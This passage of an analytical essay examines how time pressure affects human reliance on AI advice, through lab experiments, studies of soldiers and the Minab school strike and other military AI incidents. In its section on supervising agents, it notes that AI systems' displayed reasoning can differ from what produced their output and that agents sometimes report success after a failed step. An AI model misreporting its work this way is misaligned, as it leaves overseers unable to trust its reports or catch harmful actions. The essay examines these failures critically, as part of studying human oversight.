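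Time pressure helped here by correcting algorithm aversion. With plenty of time, people tended to second-guess a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. In a hurry, they followed it and equalled or exceeded its performance. The aid's accuracy justifies this reliance, so it is not automation bias. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a later experiment with 72 students and an aid that was right 95% of the time, treats following the aid as a useful rule of thumb and tests whether people keep it in a second session.

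*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) is the best-known evidence on the other side. It reports two experiments in which people screened X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid's result appeared before people inspected the image, and time pressure lowered performance with or without an aid. In the second, the result appeared after they had inspected it, and time pressure harmed only the performance of people without an aid. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite the work as a case of people relying less on automation when time is short.

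Rieger and colleagues obtained a similar result in the experiment with the mouse. Their 45 participants, all novices, had either 5 or 10 seconds per image and an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and sensitivity dropped from 2.81 to 1.96. The hurried group also needed more evidence before reporting a weapon, so it missed more weapons. The rules may explain some of this, because an unanswered image counted as "no weapon". The researchers found no sign that the hurried group depended more on the aid.

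They offer two explanations for the difference from Rice's results. The earlier experiments put people under much stronger time pressure, which may have left them no option but to follow the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy. People working alone were right 88.3% of the time, against 85% for the aid, so it was reasonable not to rely on it heavily. A later experiment in the Rice line fits the second explanation, since it suggests that following the aid in a hurry only helps if the target is hard to find.

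### Two newer experiments

Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the tissue images. They counted automation bias as cases where an expert first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side in line with a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each). In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With 19 scattered cases in each group, that gap could be chance.

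Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 7% by dividing by all judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share of reversals must have been higher among the cases where an expert was right and the AI wrong. But the experts never judged the images twice without the AI. Estimating tumour cells by eye is notoriously inconsistent, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway. The equal counts don't rule out an effect of time pressure, because the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points if we treat the judgements as independent.

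Time pressure led the experts to give more weight to the AI's figure (0.48 with the countdown, 0.41 without) and less to their own earlier estimate (0.50 with, 0.57 without). This could be sensible, because the experts' unaided estimates were worse under the countdown and the AI's were not. A separate measure of reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 under the countdown. It was lower among more experienced participants, by about the same amount for each step up in four bands of experience. Under the countdown, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2.

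Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the output of simulated face recognition software that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers in 17.7% of trials with two seconds of viewing and 14.8% with ten. This is weak evidence that hurried people defer more to the software, because their first answers were wrong more often and so differed more often from those of accurate software.

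The advice also reduced the loss of accuracy from hurrying. First answers were about five percentage points less accurate after two seconds than after ten, but final answers were only about two points less accurate. This fits Rieger and Manzey's second experiment, in which advice protected people from the effects of time pressure when it came after their own judgement. Designers have taken up the idea of holding back the advice.

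On average, participants relied on the software too little. Their final answers were right 78.9% of the time, whereas always copying the software would have made them right 92.3% of the time. But when the software was wrong, they often abandoned a correct first answer, especially if they had marked it as a guess. The same people therefore showed both algorithm aversion and automation bias in a session of about 20 minutes. On the trials where the software was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% between first and final answers when the viewing time was two seconds, and by 31% when it was ten. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, and there were only two such trials for each. A realistic aid makes few mistakes, so an experiment that uses one collects little evidence about how people handle them.

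### What explains the conflict

Time pressure doesn't always increase automation bias. The experiments show more consistently that it makes people's unaided judgement worse. How people then use the advice seems to depend largely on whether the aid is better than they are. In the face-matching task, people working alone were right 65% of the time and the software 92%, so moving towards the software helped. In the luggage task, the aid was slightly worse than the people, and they didn't move towards it.

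A reviewer's judgement also depends on whether she sees the advice before or after forming her own view. If she already has a view, she can compare it with the advice, but if she sees the advice first, she may search only until she has confirmed it. This explanation is tentative because Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments.

Studies of reliance also measure different things. Someone who consults an aid more often does not necessarily accept more of what it proposes. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart (2009) found that people planning simulated strikes used the automation more often when time ran short, with no significant change in how they approached the problem. Rosbach and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight, but that bad advice did not overturn more of their correct judgements. To establish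 automation bias, an experiment has to show that people accept more wrong output, and the recent experiments contain too little wrong output to show whether they do.

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions at the agency with 3,000 recommendations. Participants had a few seconds per item and finished within about an hour, and most were students or members of the public with nothing at stake. Experiments with soldiers come closer to one of the settings that matter here. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists at work are usually short of time because of the number of cases, not because of a countdown. A countdown forces a person to stop, whereas someone with a backlog decides how long to spend on each case, knowing that every extra minute leaves less time for the next. We can't infer from a 10-second limit what happens in the fifth hour of a backlog, so the drop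 from 90% to 40% remains an assumption.

### Alerts that never clear

Conklin and colleagues apply the research on memory and alarms to a sailor who operates a submarine's combat control system. They imagine the sailor also watching a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices and reviewing the reasoning that AI software attaches to its alerts. Evidence of an intruder appears in the same list as a notice about old printer software. The crew cannot fix some faults at sea, and some alerts come with the system as installed and never clear. The sailor learns to ignore the display, which is rational given the display's record but disastrous when an alert is real. In signal detection terms, the sailor may recognise an intrusion as well as ever but now needs far more evidence before looking up from other work. Conklin and colleagues add that the sailor is busiest at times such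 as a shallow passage through crowded waters, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage.

In a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a security vendor, security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They said that they could not deal with 67% of them and that 83% were false. By these figures, about 3,000 alerts a day go unattended, and if teams skipped alerts at random, about 500 of those would be genuine. Teams presumably skip the least plausible ones, so the true number should be much lower, but the survey does not include it. Conklin and colleagues cite research finding that between 85% and 99.4% of hospital alarms are invalid, and that staff respond more slowly to real ones as a result.

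The hospital findings make the submarine scenario plausible, but they do not show how a submarine crew would perform, and Conklin and colleagues have no measurements of one. Their central hypothesis is that data a vessel already collects, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships, can predict how well a person will review alerts.

### Supervising an agent

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a program or managing files, with little human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent is harder than checking a single prediction, because the supervisor has to keep track of the agent's goal, its plan, the tools it has chosen, the instructions it has given them and what it has already done. She is usually also the user and wants the job finished. The agent keeps asking for permission to continue,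 and after a while she stops reading the requests closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

Rare errors make this worse. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, and each step has an independent 2% chance of a harmful mistake. About 64% of its tasks will contain at least one mistake, but a supervisor who approves each step separately will see a mistake in only about one request out of 50. At that rate, the reviewer in the table caught 17% of errors. A supervisor who reviews the finished task instead has good reason to expect a mistake, but has to find it among 50 steps, some of which may be impossible to undo.

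Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct once it had passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right. Mitchell and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who approve work instead of doing it lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Their position paper reports no experiment of its own and draws heavily on evidence from earlier forms of automation and from people who use chatbots. Bainbridge's argument that skills decay without practice gives good reason to expect the same with agents. To confirm it, researchers would have to follow supervisors over months and test whether they catch fewer errors than they did at the start.

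More time would help such a supervisor only if she could trust what she reads. Mitchell et al. and Conklin et al. both warn that the reasoning an AI system displays often differs from what produced its output. Agents can also report success when a step has failed. She could therefore read every line carefully and still approve a harmful action.

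## Do soldiers defer to AI advice or distrust it?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, members of the public or pathologists. Soldiers might behave differently, but it is hard to guess whether they would trust AI more or less. Officers in a hurry may rely on software advertised as accurate, while their training may make them slower to trust anything with a lethal decision. In three recent experiments, soldiers and future officers showed little of the blind deference that critics of military AI fear, and in two of them they distrusted or ignored AI advice. But all three were surveys or short simulations, and none tested people during a real work shift.

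### Friend or enemy?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army academy for future officers, with members of the public who had done the same task. The public's answers came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, who in 2022 surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and in the cities of China and Russia. The comparison used only the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the earlier experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge, rather than simply declining as people learn more about AI.

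Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with either 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer. In the harder ones, the picture could hide one of the three features completely.

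After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the screen described as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly varied the source, its description and whether the advice was right, so about half of the advice was wrong. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not revise their answer.

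| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| – source "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – source still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

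The switching rates in the first five rows come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give much higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference, so we can't be sure how often people changed their answers. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because the cadets switched 56% as often as the public according to the text and 61% as often according to the tables.

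Neither group treated advice from AI very differently from advice from a human analyst, and the small differences in the table are not statistically significant. Participants who gave up a correct answer may therefore have been deferring to advice in general. A commander who replaced the software with an equally good human adviser might see much the same errors.

The cadets did respond to how well tested the source was said to be, switching almost twice as often when the screen described it as extensively tested. The public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence, which would be sensible if the labels were accurate. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If an army certified a poor system as well tested, this habit would make cadets more likely to follow its mistakes.

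### How many errors came from deference?

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are almost certainly too high. The researchers counted every easier round in which a participant received correct AI advice and did not switch, which would include rounds where the participant's first answer already agreed with the advice. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, which suggests that the researchers did not exclude the rounds where the participant already agreed.

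We can make a rough correction. The cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice. Suppose their first answers were equally accurate in the easier rounds, and that the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, or 258. When the AI was right, the cadets' first answers would then have been correct in about 199 rounds and wrong in about 59. They switched to the correct answer in 29 of those 59 rounds and kept a wrong answer in about 30. When the AI was wrong, they would have started with a correct answer in about 199 rounds, and they gave it up to follow the AI in 20.

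On these assumptions, cadets made about 30 errors by resisting good advice and 20 by accepting bad advice, a much smaller gap than the published percentages suggest. But they had far fewer chances to wrongly resist good advice. They did so about half the time when their first answer was wrong, and accepted bad advice about a tenth of the time when that answer was right. Even this resistance may not be distrust of AI because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, someone who doesn't switch may just be confident in the first answer.

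A reviewer can also let a wrong recommendation through by making the same mistake herself. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than chance. If the practice scores carried over, 23% of cadets would already have shared the AI's mistake when it was wrong and another 8% would have adopted it, so about 31% of the AI's errors would have passed. For the public, 48% would have shared the mistake and 18% would have adopted it, so about 66% would have passed. Poor aircraft recognition would then account for nearly three-quarters of the errors that passed in each group. Time pressure may have made first answers worse than the practice scores, which would increase that share. An army that wants its reviewers to catch such errors may gain more from teaching them to recognise aircraft than from warning them about automation bias.

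The cadets' education, which includes AI and military decision-making, may explain their results, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that it does. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But knowledge of AI did not help predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet. This counts against the simplest explanation, that knowing about AI protected people. The gap between the groups also remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, trust in AI, age and sex.

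The two surveys were also taken three years apart, and AI chatbots became common in between. The cadets all attended one American institution, while the public respondents lived in nine countries. The course director invited cadets to take the survey for a small amount of course credit. Fewer than half of those invited completed it, and they may have been the more conscientious ones.

### Approving a strike

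For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey in which people assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

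Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but that this is one study with clear limitations.

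The experiment is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's advice to a colleague's. It doesn't show whether their preference for the colleague was a mistake. A soldier who asks for more evidence before approving an AI-recommended strike on an apartment block is showing algorithm aversion only if the recommendation deserved more trust. If the system is new and the soldier can't see how it works, caution may be right. Comparing AI and human sources also can't rule out that soldiers trust both too much. They might approve 70% of strikes recommended by a human analyst and 60% of those recommended by the system, when a careful review would support only 40%.

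A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post about the article, says that the second experiment displayed three points of source data with each strike. The same commenter reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approval depends partly on who is reviewing, and better software would not remove that influence.

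Higher approval rates with the added detail are easily mistaken for better judgment. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound, and officers approve half of each kind, or 40 sound strikes and 10 unsound ones. If an explanation then raises approval to 70% for both kinds, they approve 56 sound strikes and 14 unsound ones. They are less reluctant, but no better at telling the two kinds apart. A useful explanation would raise approval of sound strikes and lower approval of unsound ones. With approval rates of 70% and 20%, for example, officers would approve 56 sound strikes and only 4 unsound ones.

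The gap between AI and human sources could have disappeared under either result. According to its abstract, *Black Box Warfare* also found that explanations led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which makes the second result more plausible. To confirm it, researchers would have to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many people approve them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

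### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds as if operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The trainees could shoot by clicking the mouse, but the rules allowed it only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

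Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels, and some had none. The labels resembled those of object-recognition software, with a box around each object and a word beside it. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees trusted their own eyes, perhaps because the researchers had told them that labels could be wrong.

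The object the stranger carried mattered much more. In the clearer version of one series, trainees were far more likely to decide correctly when a man held a rifle than when he held a camera. If Dobos and colleagues used an ordinary logit model, which turns such estimates into probabilities, their figures imply about 93% correct decisions for the rifle and 29% for the camera, meaning that roughly seven in ten trainees would have shot the man with the camera. At least in the simulation, then, trainees judged poorly by sight in the cases where a correct label could have saved someone.

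However, trainees had some reason to ignore the labels, because some were deliberately incorrect and they could not tell which. A trainee who always believed the labels would sometimes have shot an unarmed person.

The experiment is also too small to show that labels have no effect. In that series, correct labels had an estimated effect of zero compared with the average across all three label conditions. But the 95% margin of error extends from a reduction of about a third in the odds of a right decision to an increase of half. An army would care about an effect of either size. Dobos and colleagues call for tests in more complex and stressful simulations.

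### What a short experiment leaves out

In the face-matching experiment described earlier, the software was so accurate that participants hardly ever saw it fail. The West Point researchers avoided this problem by making about half of the advice wrong, which gave them many more errors to study. But people who are new to an aid that is wrong about half the time have no chance to learn to rely on it. A targeting officer who has seen a system get 500 identifications right has good reason to check the next one less closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiments with soldiers may therefore understate how much experienced users defer.

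The studies were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian clips lasted about four minutes in total, so no participant reached the point where attention usually fades. Participants also had no queue of cases waiting, so they had time to worry about a single strike. At the imaginary agency with 3,000 recommendations a day, a reviewer who worried about every case would soon have to fall behind or approve recommendations without reading them.

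Participants also knew that researchers were watching, which probably makes people more careful, particularly about civilian casualties. And they knew that nobody would die, which removes both the fear of killing a child and the fear that a missed target will kill one's own comrades the next day. We therefore can't say whether real stakes would increase or reduce approvals.

The West Point design could not detect errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. It also did not test Talbert's triage trap, which concerns candidates that software removes before anyone sees them, because it gave each person a picture to inspect.

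The largest omission from these experiments is the institution's influence on its personnel. Reports on Lavender, the Israeli system mentioned earlier, describe approvals in about 20 seconds. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the Israeli military disputes how those reports characterised the system. *Black Box Warfare* found Israeli personnel wary of AI advice, which is compatible with fast approvals, because an officer can distrust a system and still approve its output if superiors expect a certain number of targets by evening. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision higher up, not one operator's bias. Experiments on individuals can't detect these institutional causes, and making individuals more sceptical won't correct them.

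### Where each error is more likely

Algorithm aversion is the greater danger when soldiers make a few grave decisions with an unfamiliar system and can examine some of the evidence themselves. They know civilians may die, they have heard that the software makes mistakes, and it gives them a conclusion without the data behind it. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which reports experimental research on the attitudes of US troops, likewise finds that their willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Aversion can be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's computer.

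Automation bias becomes more likely as a system builds a good record, as commanders or the system's makers vouch for it, and as the number of cases grows. It is also more likely when reviewers can't check the answer for themselves, or when objecting takes time or could put them out of favour. Experiments with soldiers support only part of this. The cadets responded to a claim of extensive testing, but the effects of a long record and a heavy workload are inferences from research on other people and from the way rare errors affect a reviewer's willingness to object. A headquarters could plausibly distrust a system too much at first and later come to trust it too much, which tests on new users would not detect.

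Reducing one error may also make the other worse. A general warning that the software makes mistakes gives soldiers a reason to doubt all its advice, including advice that would have stopped them from shooting a man with a camera. With a more specific warning, for example that the software often confuses cameras with weapons in poor light, they would know when to look again and when they can reasonably rely on it.

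## What happened when fast AI-supported decisions went wrong?

The experiments with soldiers left out the people who set the pace of work, maintain the data and decide how many reviewers to employ. People in these roles seem to have mattered a great deal in the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed mostly children and took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran.

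The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so the public knows them only from officials who spoke to reporters, nearly all anonymously. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026, which The New Indian Express and Zee News summarise. Anonymous officials may have reasons to shift blame from their own office to another, or to the software. There is less doubt about who fired. According to Zee News, weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have. The head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which carried out the strike, said in May that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces.

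### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Images from 2016 show the school fenced off from the base, with its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A playground and sports markings were also visible years before the attack, but American databases still listed the site as military.

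In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop its targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

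In late February 2026, planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, because talks with Iran had collapsed and an overwhelming opening assault had been ordered. In earlier conflicts, staff could need hours to list proposed targets and judge whether each suited the operation's aims. With Maven, the targeting software described earlier, much of that work took minutes. According to the officials in Bloomberg's account, some CENTCOM personnel also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

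Senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that information about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets. The New Arab adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. It is unclear how many people further down the chain saw them.

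The proposed target then went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, who remained highly confident that it was a military site. Nobody from CENTCOM's civilian-harm team looked at it. Such teams map civilian surroundings, assess who is present and work out less dangerous ways to strike. According to The New Indian Express, CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

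On the morning of the attack, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, according to people in contact with the families cited in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit shortly after 11:15. Officials cited by Bloomberg mention two Tomahawks, while Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the compound. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

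### How many people died

The most quoted number, 168, has at least two meanings. Associated Press gives it as the total reported by Iranian state media, whereas Cohen gives it as the number of children, plus 14 adults. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeats a higher total that Iranian authorities gave to the New York Times. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, compared names across dozens of sources and grouped the victims by family.

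| Who counted | Reported by | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | Associated Press | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch | at least 175 | not given |
| Minab's prosecutor, in April | Airwars | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | Airwars | at least 157 | 123 |

The last two counts are the most reliable because they agree closely and come from later work to identify individual victims. Airwars accepts names from the prosecutor only if it also finds them in independent sources. Hindustan Times, summarising Bloomberg, also gives a count of 123 children.

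### What could a final approval have caught?

The wrong database entry was the only failure without which the others would have done no harm here. It developed over years, with no deadline. Nearly seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, and the reviews in that time were presumably less hurried than those of February 2026, but extra time doesn't help reviewers who never see the fact that would change their minds.

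The speed of the operation explains why nobody corrected the entry in the final few days. The United States had largely created that time pressure itself, since it chose when to begin the war and the target was a building that would not move. Commanders may have wanted to hit everything at once to keep Iran from hiding weapons or shooting back. That is a real military reason for a large first wave, but a weaker reason to include a site that nobody had recently checked.

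If one person needs ten minutes to compare a recent satellite image of a target with its file and search for the address online, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team once had ten people, who could have finished in three days if each worked six productive hours a day. By the time of the strike, the team had one person, who would have needed 28 days. The ten minutes are an assumption, and the larger team might have spent its days on other work. Still, a small staff could have done the check even at short notice if someone had assigned it to them.

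The team's absence may not have been decisive. The Pentagon keeps lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, a former official, told Associated Press that the cuts stopped an office from updating them, but he said people already knew they were out of date when he worked there. The staff cuts still removed a chance to find the error and made the lists less likely to improve. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found that by the end of the 2025 financial year the department had not fully implemented any objective of its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm.

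AI's role is the most disputed. Palantir, Maven's main contractor, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the failure. This is compatible with what the officials said about overreliance. If some staff relied on Maven to find stale data, and Palantir did not consider that part of Maven's function, then nobody was checking for it. That would be automation bias by omission, since people seem to have taken the absence of a flag to mean the data was current, when the software could not support that conclusion.

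There is a serious case that more AI would have prevented the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials believe the compound was a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list built up over decades, while AI mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. A scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and software can compare old and new satellite images at a scale that people can't. The argument is persuasive about the origin of the error, because the misclassification was older than Maven. It is less persuasive about the strike, because someone had to run such a comparison, and the speed of the rest of the process made it easier to approve 1,000 targets without one.

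According to Albergotti, reviewers confirm targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and would usually request a computer comparison of images if they noticed something odd. Without older and newer pictures side by side, they had little reason to request one. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, the last reviewers had causal power, since a lawyer or commander could have stopped the strike, but they lacked epistemic access. Adding another reviewer to check the same file would not have helped. Five reviewers who each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an error will all miss it about 3% of the time, but if they all rely on the same wrong entry, they can all miss it every time.

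The stage at which the error could have been caught was probably the approval of the whole list. A commander who sees that hundreds of entries are old does not know which one is a school. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry an alert and 1% of those have since become civilian. The commander must then either delay 600 strikes or accept that about six will hit civilian sites. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew enough to recognise such a choice and had the authority to order new checks, which could have changed the outcome, but they decided that speed mattered more.

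Targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether CENTCOM took this step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war also require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. A White House spokeswoman rejected the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

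### What the military changed afterwards

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the changes told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies.

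These changes address the gap that staff had wrongly expected Maven to fill. Their value depends on how many dangerous errors the software finds and how many false warnings it gives, and neither figure is public. If it flagged a third of all targets, commanders in a hurry might bypass its warnings as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones. Maven also can't correct the official database by itself, so a false entry that an analyst clears up for one operation may still be there for the next unless someone changes the original.

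The military has been slower to learn from the strike in other ways. Cohen reports that CENTCOM restricted access to interviews with those involved, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed review of all relevant intelligence that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the investigation took longer because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

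### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an American analyst nearly caused a confrontation with China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look and called off the operation.

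According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

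The formatting may have done as much damage as the false identification. An officer has an obvious reason to check a raw chatbot answer, but is likely to assume that an analyst has weighed the sources if the same answer arrives in a familiar format. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

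Human review stopped the boarding at the last moment. The officials had advantages that the reviewers of the Minab target lacked. They were dealing with one ship, the danger of boarding it was obvious enough to justify another look, and they found out that the analyst had used AI. The reason for the closer look isn't public, so we can't tell whether a routine check worked or someone happened to be suspicious. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how personnel must verify AI-generated information before acting on it.

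### Twenty seconds per target

The reports of 20-second approvals with Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 and Local Call. One said he handled dozens of targets a day at that pace. Officers checked that a target was male because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. According to the same reporting, the military widely accepted Lavender's lists after a sample check found that it was right about 90% of the time. Keating, citing +972, calls the reviewers a "rubber stamp".

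Even a perfectly attentive officer could have caught very few of the errors with the reported check. If one in ten marked people was marked by mistake, about 100 in every 1,000 would be errors, and most of these would also be men. The sources described police officers, relatives and people who had inherited a militant's telephone. To catch such errors, a reviewer would have to look into a man's communications or ask who owned the phone, and 20 seconds is too short for that.

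The Israeli military denied the substance of this account. In a statement published with the first reports, it said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The disagreement was still unresolved in 2026. It is partly about wording, because a database that ranks people by their likely membership of an armed group does much of what the sources described. It is also about whether the 20 seconds were the entire human judgement, as the sources claimed, or a final check after other analysts had done their work. The military could settle that question by publishing records of how long reviewers had each file open and how often they rejected one, but it has not done so.

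### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Armed forces faced similar problems long before chatbots. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had less than four minutes between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

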